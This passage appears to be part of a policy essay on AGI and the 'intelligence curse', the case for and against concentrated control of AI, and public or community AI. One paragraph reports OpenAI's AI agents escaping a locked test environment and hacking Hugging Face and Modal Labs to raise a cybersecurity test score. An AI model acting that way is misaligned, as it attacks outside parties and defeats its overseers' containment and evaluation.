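All of this assumes that companies and governments still need people as customers, workers or taxpayers. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine consider what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a person can, ended that need.

Drago and Laine start from the idea that powerful institutions treat people well partly because they need them. A government builds schools because educated people earn more and pay more tax, and a technology company offers free meals because good programmers can work elsewhere. If AI does the work more cheaply, both lose that reason to treat people well. The government then gets more and more of its income from taxing AI companies, and people who no longer produce anything have little to bargain with.

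Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with plenty of oil or minerals to neglect their people because government revenue comes from those resources. They will conclude that the curse has begun if rich countries' budgets start to depend on AI companies the way oil states' budgets depend on oil. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

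Their remedy has three parts: prevent catastrophes, spread AI widely and make institutions more democratic. To spread AI, they want developers not only to cut its price but also to favour tools that complement workers over systems that replace them. A translator who can handle four times as many documents with AI still has work to sell, but she would have none if her client could get the same translations from AI alone, even if she had an excellent copy of the model herself.

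The argument most needs evidence that people will be neglected once their work isn't needed. Oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that fear.

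Economists and political scientists also disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found no such "resource curse". Andersen and Michael Ross re-examined the same data and agreed that this might be right before the 1970s, but found that oil had clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. They think this changed because governments in developing countries took over oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies.

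Even if Andersen and Ross are right, their finding is about dictatorships that fail to become democracies. Many readers will care more about whether an established democracy would abandon its citizens. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example. This is only partly reassuring, because Norway has always needed people to run its ministries and serve in its army, and AGI might take over even those jobs.

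*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI use now, while governments still have a reason to care what citizens want. But it lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most people live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

How quickly workers would lose out is also uncertain. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in 12 industrialised economies, wages would rise if technology reduced the share of national income that goes to labour. This can happen because total income grows by more than labour's share of it shrinks. The result assumes competitive markets, though, so it wouldn't apply if a few AI companies could charge whatever they liked.

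Drago and Laine's remedy also has a gap, because wide access doesn't ensure that AI complements workers. An employer can download an open model too and use it to replace them. Threshing machines were a problem for labourers because many farmers could afford them. Drago and Laine accept that tools which keep people in work will do so only for a while. In April 2025 they expected people to keep an advantage for at least a few years in vague tasks and tasks that need a lot of background knowledge, and they were encouraged by the success of programming tools that left a person in charge. By June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing the large majority of the code that went into the company's products and systems, so people may keep their advantage in programming for less time than Drago and Laine hoped.

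After that, they expect people to shift towards owning AI, delegating to it and setting its goals. Owning a copy of a model won't earn much if everyone has the same one. The money will go to whoever owns the data centres and the land, and everyone else will need a vote that still influences decisions.

### The case for keeping control in a few hands

Some people who worry about concentrated power still don't want developers to publish the most capable models. After publication, nobody can recall or repair the copies, even if the model turns out to help people make biological weapons. Anyone with enough skill can also remove the model's safeguards and pass on the altered version.

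*Pacing the Frontier* argues that AI may soon do much of the research needed to build better AI, so that its abilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control them. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. They want "the option to buy time", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, but don't ask for a pause now.

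They want governments involved because no company wants to slow down alone. Suppose two laboratories each value a shared slowdown at 3 and a race at 1. A laboratory that races while its rival slows down gets 4, and the rival gets 0. Each laboratory does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. If a government could detect racing and impose a penalty worth 2, each would do better by slowing down, whatever its rival did. Such an agreement is easier to check when all the most advanced training is done by a few companies with enormous data centres.

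The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but they disagree about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. It also quotes John Schulman, of the AI company Thinking Machines, who would like the laboratories to design the system themselves before the government intervenes.

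The letter therefore supports closed models less than it may seem to. It is about the speed of new development, and a government could slow the next big training run while leaving existing open models alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI backs the idea as a company and hopes to work on it with "the open-source community". Still, a slowdown would be harder to enforce if many groups could use a published model to automate their own research.

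Closed laboratories can also lose control of their AI. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". One of the models was an unreleased prototype whose weights OpenAI had never published. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

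When only a few systems exist, one decision can also affect everyone who uses them. The US government's order in June took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from all their users for several weeks, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), which describes a policy with few rules and little transparency. Drago and Laine worry about a worse case, in which one company or government controls AGI, it or a successor turns out to be corrupt, and nobody else is strong enough to stop it. Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called the belief that only tight company control can keep people safe "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

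Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose a single controller has a 5% chance over ten years of abusing a dangerous system or losing control of it. Suppose instead that 1,000 organisations hold the system, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an equally bad disaster in that time. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.5%, so central control looks safer. But if better defences stop nine out of ten of these disasters, the chance falls to about 1%, and wide distribution looks safer.

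This assumes that the organisations act independently and that the disasters are equally bad, which may not be true. But it explains why Drago and Laine put preventing catastrophes before spreading AI. They want laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA, cities to test sewage for new diseases, and programmers to use AI to rewrite old, insecure software. Until such defences exist, there is a strong case for holding back the most dangerous models, but a much weaker one for holding back a model that helps with tax forms.

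Scott's objection to *Pacing the Frontier* is again about who decides. The letter doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would oversee the companies, and the signatories' employers have great influence over any resulting rules. Expensive safety tests could also shut out universities and small developers. A citizen could reasonably feel that AI was being imposed on them whether the laboratories were speeding up or slowing down.

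### Arrangements that give people a say

Several kinds of project try to give the public more influence than either a free account or a downloaded model does.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly provided AI | A government agency or publicly funded institute | Taxpayers, often with private partners | Working models and shared computers |
| Community-run tools | The people who run the tool | Members, donors or the users themselves | Mostly individual accounts |
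| Consultation by an AI company | The company, after it has heard from the public | The company | One model trained on rules the public voted for |

In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier proposes that the US government fund a model and have an accountable agency run it. Private companies could still operate, but they would have to compete with the public model on price, quality and ethical standards. The government would decide how developers trained the model and how people could use it, so voters would have some influence, though only the indirect kind they have over any agency.

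Existing projects are more modest. Aspen Digital describes Empire AI, a partnership between New York State and its universities that provides computing power for research, and SEA-LION, which also gets much of its support from governments. In 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with open training code and documented data. It addresses many of Scott's complaints about secrecy, but it was well behind the best commercial models. These projects show that public bodies can build useful AI, but not that citizens feel more in control as a result.

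Public ownership can also be an imposition. Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) opposes a similar proposal by the journalist Ezra Klein, arguing that people are rightly sceptical of the government's ability to regulate AI. From the opposite political side, Scott criticises a White House order directing agencies to buy models that fit the administration's idea of neutrality. A government that can set such terms for the models it buys could also set them for a model it owned, and people who had voted against that government might prefer to rent a model from a company.

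In Aspiration's *Power and Public*, people who work on open technology ask who gets to define the "public" in public AI. One of them described pressure on Mexico's government to adopt AI to look modern, with large companies offering the tools for free. Mexicans could end up with a "public" service that they had no part in choosing and that a foreign company controls.

An American experiment by Lee and Yang (2026), *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, should show whether a public AI assistant attracts people who would otherwise choose no assistant, or mainly takes customers from private companies. Lee and Yang planned to ask about 5,000 adults to make ten choices each between imaginary assistants that differ in price, quality and usage limits. Half the participants see only ChatGPT and Gemini. The rest also see a government assistant, which sometimes runs on the government's own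 system and sometimes on Google's and OpenAI's. The survey was due to finish in April 2026, but the trial's registry entry gives no results.

Unlike most evidence on attitudes to AI, the experiment separates the effect of ownership from the effects of price and quality. But participants can choose or refuse the government assistant as they would any other product, and they have no say in how it works. A preference for it could reflect trust in the government or worries about privacy, and would not show that people felt less imposed upon.

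Community-run tools give their users more direct control. Dash suspects that many small, accountable tools already exist without the publicity that large companies can buy, though he gives no count. In *AI, I tried to love you*, Nathan Schneider, who studies the ownership of technology, describes a year of trying to use AI on his own terms. He ran small models on his computer and phone for language practice and technical help, without sending his questions to the companies that made the models. He also wanted agents for longer tasks, but his equipment couldn't run a capable enough model, so he had to rent one from a company's cloud.

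His verdict was "Meh". He concluded that AI can be loyal to its user and useful for well-chosen purposes, but that he could ignore it for most of what he valued. He built trial apps for dozens or hundreds of dollars instead of thousands, yet hardly anyone used them, and he suspects they were worse because he made them alone. This is one expert's experience, and someone less skilled would probably have given up sooner, but it suggests that control over a tool can satisfy a person without making them enthusiastic about AI.

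Giandana Gigena (2026) is more hopeful in *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital-rights group Access Now. He presents open initiatives as evidence that openness can increase people's agency over AI and lead to lasting independence. Whether it does will depend partly on how each project is run. If two volunteers make all the decisions, users of an open tool may have no more say than a company's customers.

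Consultation gives a say to people who don't want to run AI systems themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained a small model on the most popular rules. In tests, it was about as capable as a model trained on the company's own rules and showed less social bias. Anthropic decided how much influence the public had, and later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

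Formal consultation could give people more say if the organiser had to follow the result, or at least explain why it hadn't. It could also cover decisions that matter more to people than how a chatbot responds, such as whether a benefits office should use AI at all. Even research on who should govern AI can leave out public participation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), survey respondents compared pairs of proposed regulations from either government authorities or technology firms, with no option for the people affected to help write them.

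The best evidence that having a say in a decision changes how people feel comes from research outside AI. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had an experimenter set students a target for a piece of work. Some students could give their views beforehand, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change the target, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

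The stakes were small, and nobody's job was at risk. If the result carries over to AI, consulting people could make them feel less that the technology is being imposed on them, even when they don't get their way. Consultation could also be misused. A town could sign a contract for a data centre and then hold a courteous public hearing, which would probably make some residents less angry even though the decision had already been made.
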